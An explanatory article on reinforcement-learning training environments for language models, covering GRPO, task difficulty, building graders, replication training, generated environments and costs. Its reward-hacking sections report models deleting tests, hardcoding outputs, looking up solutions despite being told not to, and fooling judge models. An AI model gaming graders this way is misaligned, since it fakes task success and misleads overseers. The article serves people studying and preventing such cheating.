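# Scaling training environments as a route to general AI, and the case for new training ideas as compute multipliers

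## What training environments are and what AI companies hope to get from them

A training environment is a contained task on which a language model practises. The model might get an assignment and a copy of a software project, or an imitation of a booking website or spreadsheet program, and a program or another model scores what it does. AI companies build many such environments and use the scores to adjust their models by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. One aim is to make models better at the tasks they practise, such as filing expense reports. The larger hope is that a model with enough varied practice will also become good at work it has never practised, and that this will eventually lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Critics think that the method needs far too much data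 for each skill and that the field still has to find better ways of training.

### From predicting text to practising tasks

Models practice in environments late in their training, after pretraining has taught them to predict text. In pretraining, developers cut a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The pretraining data for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contained 45 trillion tokens of text and images. A model learns a great deal this way, but the objective only measures how well it predicts its source material, which includes broken code as well as working code.

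Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds a check on whether the work succeeded. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training language models after pretraining. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which might check whether the answer to a sum is correct.

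Suppose an online shop's repository, the folder that holds its program's files, contains a function that subtracts a voucher twice, so a test fails because the price is 80 instead of 90. The *environment* is a sealed copy of this repository on a virtual computer, together with the actions the model can take, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. The *task* is an instruction ("fix the voucher calculation") and a *grader*, which here runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from reading the instruction to handing in the edited files. Developers start several rollouts from identical copies of the repository, and the number of rollouts is the *group size*. If one rollout in four repairs the function, the *pass rate* is 25%.

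A model can pass the tests without repairing the function. It could delete the failing test, or write code that returns 90 for this one voucher and leaves the bug in place. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score from the grader without doing the task. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. Robustness against reward hacking was the quality these people most consistently asked for.

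The same interviews show that people use these words loosely. An imitation of a spreadsheet program may contain hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one, because setting up a repository takes fairly little work. A company that advertises ten thousand environments may therefore offer less variety than one with a few hundred.

### How scores change the model

A training algorithm uses the grader's score to update the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, normally needs a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should score, so that the algorithm can tell whether the result was better than expected. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task,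 which saves a good deal of computing.

Each attempt then receives an *advantage*. For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In the voucher example, the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The other common convention for the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, changes these values to +1.5 and −0.5 but keeps their signs. *OR Else* (2026) mentions the choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.

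The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the three failures less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the successful attempt spent ten minutes on an irrelevant file before finding the bug, the update reinforces reading that file as well as fixing the bug, and only comparison over many groups can separate the two. The full objective has two more terms that keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

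The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages when a model gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the spread is then small. If only one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it scores +3.87, but if eight succeed, each scores +1. DeepSeek later dropped the division, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the group mean, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25 in the voucher example.

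With or without the division, if every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Environment builders therefore care a lot about difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested retiring a task at around 70%. Group size also matters, because at a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 contains at least one success only about 28% of the time, compared with about 73% for a group of 64. Hard tasks therefore take many rollouts to learn from. If the model never solves a task, it can't learn from that task until its ability improves for some other reason.

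### From mathematics to office work

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes training that improved the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, which suggested that more would raise it further. The announcement gave no details of the algorithm.

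DeepSeek published a training recipe in January 2025. It applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first showing the model worked examples. Simple rules rewarded mathematics answers that matched the known answer, code that passed its tests, and responses that kept to a set format. In each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. Over the course of training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. It also began to write much longer solutions and check its own work more, although nobody had trained it on examples of that.

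Skill at checkable mathematics did not by itself make either system good at everything else. Human judges clearly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese in a single answer. DeepSeek attributed the poor writing and open-ended answers to narrow training, and added training stages with other kinds of data to produce the finished R1. But these early models practised on only a few kinds of problem, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about what training on a much wider range would do.

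Companies have since widened the range of training tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports using about 85,000. Roughly 50,000 were web searches, 25,000 were repairs to real software, and 6,000 were problems to solve by writing and running code. The remaining 4,417 came from 1,827 synthetic environments built by an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps). In one example, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou under rules such as never repeating a city or restaurant and keeping to a tighter food budget if the second night's hotel is expensive. Finding a plan that fits takes a long search, but a short program can check one. Commercial demand has also broadened. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected strong growth in office work such as updating customer records or making slides from a brief. Developers can have models rebuild existing software to match the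 original exactly (replication training).

The recent *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model whose architecture changed a good deal, but it introduces no new algorithm for the training that follows pretraining. For that stage, DeepSeek focused on automated pipelines that produce tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment and a verification system. The report credits the scale, diversity and checkability of these tasks with "essentially all of the observed gains", and concludes that work on data and environments currently yields much larger gains than new post-training algorithms do. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. Because DeepSeek held the algorithm fixed, any gains from this stage had to come from the data and environments, but the set-up doesn't measure what a better algorithm would have added.

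### The bet and its rival

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) summarizes the companies' strategy as the idea that if developers train AIs to accomplish millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse environments, "then we'll basically have built AGI". This training is supposed to create general problem-solving skill, such as the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubts that this will be enough. The optimists he describes accept that models need enormous amounts of practice, but they answer that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, and that the relevant measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a session. A model might not even need to update its weights on the job if its context window,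 the amount of material it can take in at once, could hold six months of experience at a firm.

People who see scaling training environments as a route to general AI don't have to believe that every skill will have its own environment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), where he described generalisation as the aim.

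The rival claim is that this route lacks something that new training ideas have to supply. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides the field's history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a second age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. Patel's own complaint is that models need far more practice than people do. He writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 uses only 16 attempts per question,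 but that is still many more than a student makes.

People who want new training ideas often express an idea's value as a *compute multiplier*, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes an example from Amodei in which a multiplier of two cuts the cost of reaching a certain coding score from $10 million to $5 million.

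The two positions overlap, since a company can build environments and look for better algorithms at the same time, and a better algorithm would make each environment more valuable. They differ on whether new ideas are necessary. If environments alone lead to general ability at a price that companies can pay, new ideas would only reduce the cost. If progress levels off before that point, companies will need new ideas, and spending more on environments will not replace them.

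### What "general" would have to mean

Patel proposes two tests for an AI that has had enough of this training. Put into Texas politics in 1948, it should give better advice than Lyndon Johnson could on winning that year's Senate race. Given $100 million in 2002, it should be able to build SpaceX. Nobody can run either test, and both require exceptional ability, which most people lack despite being generally intelligent. But the tests involve the right kind of work, because an election campaign or a rocket company has no automatic grader, takes years to show results, and can't be restarted from the same point for another thousand attempts.

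A practical test has to specify how different the work is from the training. Both sides expect improvement on new tasks in familiar environments, so results in new environments are more informative. DeepSeek tested V3.2 on several tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools had not appeared in its reinforcement learning, and took the improvement as evidence that the model's reasoning strategies carry over. This supports the bet, but only for transfer to similar work, because the benchmarks consist of automatically scored software tasks much like the ones in training. Work that no grader can score is a harder case, and Amodei gives a mission to Mars and writing a novel as examples. He is almost certain that models will become capable of such work, but it is where his remaining doubt lies.

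Besides distance, it is useful to measure how much material an AI needs to learn from. People become useful in a job by learning how a particular organisation works, from a few months of experience that nobody else has had. A general AI would need to do the same from a similarly small amount of material, whether it keeps what it learns in its context window or its weights.

Another measure, perhaps the most practical one, is how many environments a model needs to learn each new occupation. If the companies are right, this number should fall as the model trains on more environments, until it needs almost none. If their critics are right, each occupation will keep needing its own large supply of tasks, and ability will drop quickly outside the fields that someone has paid to cover. Revenue can't show which side is right. Patel himself expects companies to earn a great deal by training models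 on common office tasks, however inefficiently, and a model could do all of those tasks well but still fail at a job for which nobody had built an environment.

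## How human work is turned into training environments

A person can learn to make a pivot table, which groups and totals the rows of a spreadsheet, by watching a colleague do it once. To teach a model the same thing by reinforcement learning, developers need a working spreadsheet program, some data, a written assignment, an automatic check, and a way to reset all of it hundreds of times. Barber and Denain give a pivot table of revenue by region as an example of a task that environments can support. Although the task is small, most of the problems that occur in building environments can arise with it.

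### A pivot table from start to finish

Developers first choose work that is worth automating and possible to score. Making pivot tables qualifies because analysts do it all the time and the totals are either right or wrong. Deciding which figures would persuade a sceptical board is probably worth more to a company, but it is less likely to become a training task because it is much harder to score.

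Engineers then build the setting. They can seldom use the real product, because each attempt would change a real account that nobody could restore. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that builds imitations of applications such as email, banking and holiday rentals. The system treats the application's database, rather than the picture on the screen, as the state of the environment. Each rollout gets its own copy of the database, so every attempt starts from the same state and many can run in parallel. Tasks with this property are *replayable*. For the pivot table, the setting might be an imitation of Excel and a workbook that lists 2,400 sales from 2024 and 2025, each with a date, a region and an amount.

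The imitation only needs the features that its tasks require, but those features must work fully. If a task involves filtering a pivot table by year, an imitation of Excel can leave out charts, but it is useless if the filter doesn't work. Pandya and colleagues tested whether this depth matters by training models on shallow and deep imitations of two websites. On the live recipe site, shallow training lowered the success rate from 80% to 75%, while deep training raised it to 85%. On a site for sharing AI models, the rate stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so a five-point change is only a couple of tasks, and the harm from shallow environments is less certain than the benefit from deep ones.

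The next step is to write the instruction: "On a new sheet, make a pivot table of total 2025 revenue by region, largest first." It has to mention everything the grader will check. If the grader checks for a sheet called "Summary" and the instruction doesn't ask for one, correct work will fail. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the usual division of labour. Software engineers build the environment, and contractors from the relevant profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. An accountant, for instance, would know that real sales data contains refunds and would include some.

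The grader opens the saved workbook and compares it with a reference solution. It might check that a pivot table exists, that the table draws on all 2,400 rows, and that the total for each region matches. *Echoverse* grades changes in a similar way, by comparing the database before and after the attempt. A language model makes the final comparison, so an answer of $288 can match a reference of $287.62. The model is given only the result and the reference, without the agent's own account of its work. This prevents the common error of a judging model accepting an agent's false report of success.

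Someone also has to show that the task is solvable. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible, unless another annotator has done a "blind solve", completing the task without seeing the solution. An annotator who tries this with the pivot table might find that the refunds are on a second sheet, which the instruction leaves out. *Echoverse* uses an agent to check solvability. The agent can operate the application and read its source code and database, so it can tell an impossible goal from a hard one.

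Impossible tasks are common when models build the environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in newly generated web environments were feasible. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%, after which the gains levelled off. One defect can also ruin many tasks. Pandya and colleagues describe a guest-count control that people use easily but an agent can't operate reliably, so every booking task that depends on it fails. When they repaired a single environment, the success rate of the model trained on it rose from 16.2% to 38.5%.

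Before training starts, the builders try to cheat the grader themselves. A model could calculate the revenue totals some other way and type them in as plain numbers, or it could copy the reference solution if somebody had left it in the folder. A grader that only reads the cells would pass both. The builders can block the first trick by having the grader change a few sales, refresh the table and check that the totals change too. They can block the second by keeping the reference solution outside the sealed computer.

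The developers then measure the current model's pass rate on the task. If the rate is suitable, they train on the task until the model has mostly mastered it, then retire the task or replace it with a harder version, perhaps one with the region names in a separate table. Successful rollouts can also serve as worked examples for supervised training, which needs only one good attempt per task.

### Keeping tasks within the model's reach

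GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of G rollouts at a pass rate of p contains at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^G

If a model's pass rate on a task is 2%, the probability of at least one success in 64 rollouts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With 128 rollouts, it is about 92%. These figures help explain why the practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed set their minimum pass rate at 2–3%, or at one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

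The two standards differ slightly, though, since one success in 64 rollouts is an observed rate of 1.6% and one in 128 is 0.8%. A task with a true pass rate of 2% will, by chance, show no success in 64 rollouts about 27% of the time, so a builder who runs the test once and discards the failures will throw away more than a quarter of such tasks. Running 128 rollouts reduces this share to about 8% but doubles the compute.

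A model can still learn from a task it passes 70% of the time, because a group of 16 rollouts will contain both successes and failures more than 99% of the time. One interviewee suggested retiring tasks at that point, which makes sense because the model would probably learn more from the same number of rollouts on a harder task. The interviewee also suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may start to solve the 0% tasks as it improves. Including those tasks only works if someone has already shown that they can be solved.

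*Echoverse* uses a filter for reinforcement learning that needs less compute. The starting model tries each task four times, and the developers keep the tasks it solves once, twice or three times. A task with a true pass rate of 2% would be kept about 8% of the time, so the method favours tasks of middling difficulty. Builders can also rewrite a task instead of discarding it. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that makes an existing task harder, easier or more varied, whichever should bring it closest to the limit of the current model's ability. With either method, the choice of difficulty becomes outdated as the model learns.

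### Hand-built tasks and copied software

The pivot table is an example of the hand-built method, in which people write each assignment and engineers copy the software it requires. Many copies imitate a single website, such as a food delivery service, but builders have moved on to workplace programs such as Slack and Salesforce. According to Kourabi and Patel, they can also combine these programs. For example, a coding task might include a Slack channel where a simulated colleague asks for a change halfway through. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

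Copying software well takes more work than copying its appearance. A researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders let an AI write the copy and barely check it. The researcher thought this had led to a great many useless environments.

Programming needs less of this manual work, because software projects already keep records that developers can turn into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how the SWE-rebench project does this with pull requests, which are proposed code changes, usually with an explanation of the problem they solve. The project started with 450,000 pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A model worked out how to install each software project, and the pipeline then ran the tests before and after the original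 developer's fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no test that had passed broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests at the start.

This procedure supplies a reference solution and proof that the task can be solved, without extra work. When developers want more tasks than the records contain, they can have a model insert bugs into working code and keep the bugs that make at least one existing test fail. Office work offers fewer such shortcuts because a firm may have thousands of old spreadsheets but will rarely have kept the request, the starting data and a test of the result together.

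### Replication training

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of the environment company Mechanize proposed getting far more out of existing software by having models practise rebuilding whole programs or features. A task in this *replication training* consists of a detailed specification and a reference implementation, which is the existing program. The model has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. Training would start with simple command-line tools, such as programs for obscure kinds of encryption, and move on to websites, professional software and games.

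In the spreadsheet example, the model would rebuild the pivot-table feature instead of making a single pivot table. The grader would give the same workbooks to the original and the copy and compare the results. Nobody has to work out the right answers, because the original program produces them for any input. Barnett and colleagues expect such tasks to train a model to read instructions closely, notice its own mistakes, and maintain the quality of its work over projects that would take a person months.

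*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) shows how developers can produce replication tasks in bulk. Its pipeline made 200 tasks for a benchmark, and the paper notes that the same pipeline can generate training data. An agent compiles an open-source program and removes the source code, leaving the compiled program and its documentation. Another agent run tries the original program on many inputs and records its behaviour as tests, nearly 249,000 across all the tasks. The pipeline discards any test that the original doesn't pass consistently and any that a dummy program passes. The model attempting the task never sees the tests, but it can run the original any number of times, so it can discover any behaviour the tests require.

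Behavioural comparison can score very long tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of the same kind made with the evaluation organisation METR, includes a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt the toolkit in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

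Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take a lot of engineering effort and that programmers seldom have to copy existing software exactly, except when they move a program to a new language or replace an old system. They also doubt that replication training will lead to the automation of all work. They suspect that a model trained this way could build complex software from a precise design but still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

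Another problem is that models have probably seen the source code of popular open-source programs during pretraining and may partly remember it. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, though it could not rule out some effect. Comparing outputs also ignores how well the code is written. The models that Yang and colleagues tested tended to put everything in one file, unlike human programmers, and a grader that checks only behaviour does not penalise this.

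### Environments written by models

Replication training depends on software that people have already written. Developers can also have a language model invent the environment, in one of two main ways. The model can imitate the software by generating a response to each action, or it can write a real program that then runs on its own. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, prefer real programs, because a model that imitates software needs an expensive call at every step and sometimes makes things up. An imitated spreadsheet, for example, might show a total that doesn't match its rows.

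*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger systems that write real programs, built at Renmin University of China and ByteDance. The system takes its themes from descriptions of existing online tools and from product documents. For each theme, an agent searches the web for data and arranges it into a database, and a coding agent writes tools for reading and changing that data. The system keeps a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests, which is a lenient standard. It produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

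The system writes tasks in two ways. In the first, it picks a chain of tools in which each uses the previous one's output, runs the chain, and has a model write a question that the result answers. A judging model then scores attempts against a checklist. In the second, a model writes the question first, then a program that solves it and a script that checks the answer. Either way, the system keeps a task only if an agent solves it in at least two of five attempts.

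Dong and colleagues then trained models on increasing numbers of these environments. The average score on four types of test task rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with the full set, and most of the gain came from the first 500. Web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, accounted for about half of the average improvement. This is good evidence that generated environments can teach useful skills, but the improvement was more concentrated in one type of task than the average suggests.

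*Agent World Model* describes a system that generated 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, starting from only 100 popular website names. Whenever code failed to run, the system returned the error message to the model for correction. Even so, when two other models reviewed a sample of 100 environments, they found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged that 14% and 11.5% of the tasks could not be completed. In training, about a quarter of the tasks were never solved. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but if the reviewers' figures are right, up to about half of those unsolved tasks could be impossible.

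The choice of grader also affected the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of tool use. The model scored 55 after training with a judging model alone, 60 with code checks alone, and 66 with a judging model that also received the results of the code checks. Code can verify what changed in the database, but it may wrongly fail an attempt when the environment malfunctions. The judging model can catch some of these cases.

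Several recent systems change the order in which they create the parts of a task, to avoid producing impossible tasks. *AutoGym* (2026) criticises pipelines that write a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution. It first defines the valid solutions and the checking criteria, then builds the environment around them. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) generates the instruction, files, solution, grader and configuration in sequence, with each stage using the records of the earlier ones. This prevents mistakes such as a grader that looks for a file the instruction doesn't call for. *CrossEnv* (2026) covers tasks that span several applications, where the data must also be consistent. For example, a customer must have the same name in the sales spreadsheet and the email program.

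Counting generated environments can be misleading. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that a new environment has to differ in something the agent can notice, such as the actions it can take or how the software responds. A new workbook in the same spreadsheet program adds a task, and further attempts at that task only add rollouts. By this standard, a thousand spreadsheet programs that behave identically are one environment, even if their code differs.

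### Reward hacking as a production fault

When a model gets a high score without doing the task, the builders have usually left a loophole. Barber and Denain heard of models that searched online for a published solution, and of others that looked through a project's history and found the later version where its developers had fixed the bug. Builders can prevent this by cutting off internet access and deleting the later history.

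Telling models not to cheat is a poor substitute for blocking their internet access. When Yang and colleagues gave models internet access but told them not to cheat, nine language-model judges flagged cheating by the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so detecting cheating afterwards was also unreliable.

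A model can also learn to exploit the grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in environments that change while they work, reports that an agent in training began to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judging model to pass failed attempts. An extra check on the style of the output solved the problem. The developers also tested the grader directly by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not matter and checking whether the verdict changed accordingly. For the pivot table, a builder could change the font, which should still pass, and then remove one region, which should fail.

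Tests written by programmers can also be gamed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, and asked models to write patches that would pass the tests but behave differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures probably overstate what would happen in ordinary training, because the models were deliberately looking for flaws and were shown part of the correct fix. Without it, the stronger model's rate fell to 32%. All the tasks came from two projects.

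Rajan also examined data used to train a coding model. Of 873 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases. One of the wrong patches made an exception for the exact case that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table.

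It is less clear how much harm such errors do. Rajan cites an experiment on basic Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points. Harder tasks leave more room for cheating, and a model's habit of seeking reward might carry over to other work, but one or two leaky tests will not necessarily spoil a training run.

### Why quality control limits output

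Graders are hard to repair. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the cheats, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct solution and would have penalized good work. A model asked to judge whether the remaining tests blocked the cheats was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that Rajan could check. The method that worked was to run every new test on both the correct solution and the cheat, and keep it only if the correct solution passed and the cheat failed. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

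People still have to do much of the checking. The maintainers of another software benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours on a new version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then made a single round of attempts to get wrong patches past the tests in a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired set, and the tests for 23 of them still accepted one. These tasks had a known correct solution and existing tests, which a new office task doesn't have.

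Environment companies can't scale up simply by hiring more people. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck". Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their tasks and make sure they aren't submitting the output of a language model. Another founder said that the difficulty of making enough tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. Automatic generation removes much of the writing, but the tasks still need checking, and a pipeline that produces ten times as many tasks also produces ten times as many possible faults.

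### Who builds the environments

By January 2026, more than 35 companies had emerged to sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They compete with larger firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can quickly find hundreds of specialists. The two groups have begun to merge. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of workplace applications, including spreadsheets. According to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and graders, and Deeptune supplies the software they run in.

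AI companies both buy from these firms and compete with them. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, while OpenAI buys from fewer and is building its own team of human experts. An in-house team avoids the suppliers' margins and keeps the company's training priorities secret. Google has another advantage because it owns a real spreadsheet program and knows how hundreds of millions of people use its office software. Other software makers are natural partners because they know their own products best, but some would rather keep agents out. Amazon, for example, has blocked most agents from its site.

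Fewer environments are public. The company Prime Intellect runs an open collection, Wang and colleagues released *Agent World Model*, and Microsoft Research released four of its *Echoverse* applications for testing. Most of the evidence on quality comes from public work because commercial suppliers mostly sell closed environments under exclusive contracts. Their products may be better or worse than the public ones, but outsiders have little way to find out.

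## How many tasks the strategy needs and what they cost

In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated that if an AI company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as it already uses for pretraining, it would need enough training tasks to occupy one person for about 10,000 years. They started from DeepSeek-R1, which they assumed was trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break.

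Barnett and colleagues estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute). Matching a large pretraining budget would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. If the compute per problem stays the same, the model would need 600 million problems, or about 6,000 years of human work. They give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They estimate that GPT-3's training text took tens of thousands of years to write, but people had already written it for other reasons, whereas somebody has to make most of the tasks.

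The answer depends on how much compute the model spends on each task:

human time = (total compute × human time per task) / (group size × passes × tokens per rollout × compute per token)

A pass is one run through all the tasks. In the table, one setting varies at a time and the budget stays at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Change from R1's settings | Human time | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 years | 600 million |
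| Group size of 8 instead of 16 | 12,000 years | 1.2 billion |
| Group size of 64 instead of 16 | 1,500 years | 150 million |
| Twice as many passes | 3,000 years | 300 million |
| Rollouts ten times as long, on tasks of the same length | 600 years | 60 million |
| Rollouts ten times as long, on tasks that take a person ten times as long | 6,000 years | 60 million |

Barnett and colleagues say that nobody knows whether group sizes and passes will rise or fall. A year later, in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) gave 8 or 16 as the usual group size and 64 for hard tasks such as writing code for graphics chips, so group size alone could change the estimate by a factor of eight. A larger model uses more compute per token, which lowers the number of tasks. The count of 600,000 problems is also doubtful. DeepSeek's published recipe for R1-Zero used 10,400 batches of 32 questions,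 or at most 333,000 questions, which would lower the estimate to a little over 3,000 years.

The estimate also counts years of continuous work, with no nights or weekends off. Barnett and colleagues compare the total to big software projects such as Windows Server 2008 or the game *GTA V*, which they put at around 10,000 years of effort each. If those are ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, 10,000 years of continuous work equals more than four such projects.

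A bigger limitation is that the estimate starts from a compute budget and works out how much practice would use it up. The hope that this much practice would produce general ability rests on an analogy with GPT-3, which became broadly capable once OpenAI had trained it on enough varied text. A model might generalise after 500 years of varied tasks, or still not generalise after 50,000.

### What it costs to train on one task

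Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) worked out how much a company spends on compute for a single task. They began with the price of xAI's model Grok 4, then $15 per million output tokens. They treated this price as the cost of the computing time, because a company that uses its chips for training can't sell that time to customers.

They then needed the length of a rollout. An attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, but in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens for the following year. With 64 rollouts per task, this gives:

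500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

Companies use a task in several research and production runs. Erdil and colleagues assumed five runs, which brings the cost of using a task over its lifetime to $2,400. With the 100,000 tokens of August 2025, that lifetime cost is $480, so they thought paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient.

The estimate's group size of 64 is taken from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published recipe uses 16. Using 16 rollouts would lower the cost to $120 per run, or $600 over five runs. However, the estimate also leaves out the cost of updating the weights, because the price of output tokens covers only generating the rollouts. In one of the training runs that Chen and colleagues measured, 64 of the 256 chips updated the weights, which would add about a third to the cost.

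Ryan Greenblatt gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a company might do 100 to 1,000 of them per task, so training on a hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000.

In the comments, a reader traced nearly all of the gap between the two estimates to the cost of a rollout, which Erdil and colleagues put at $7.50. The 320 rollouts they assumed (64 in each of five runs) fall within Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are small and don't need much reasoning, and that the API prices customers pay to use a model may be three times what the computing costs the company. At a third of the API price, a rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50, which is in the middle of his cost range. He agreed that the gap is much smaller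 for the hardest software tasks.

Another reader of the Redwood Research post thought Greenblatt's estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might have 100 steps with 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 in all. But a batch normally contains attempts at many tasks. In two of the runs that Chen and colleagues describe, each batch of 512 rollouts covered 32 problems. The figure of 10,000 rollouts could be right for an imitation spreadsheet program with hundreds of tasks, but it is too many for one software repair.

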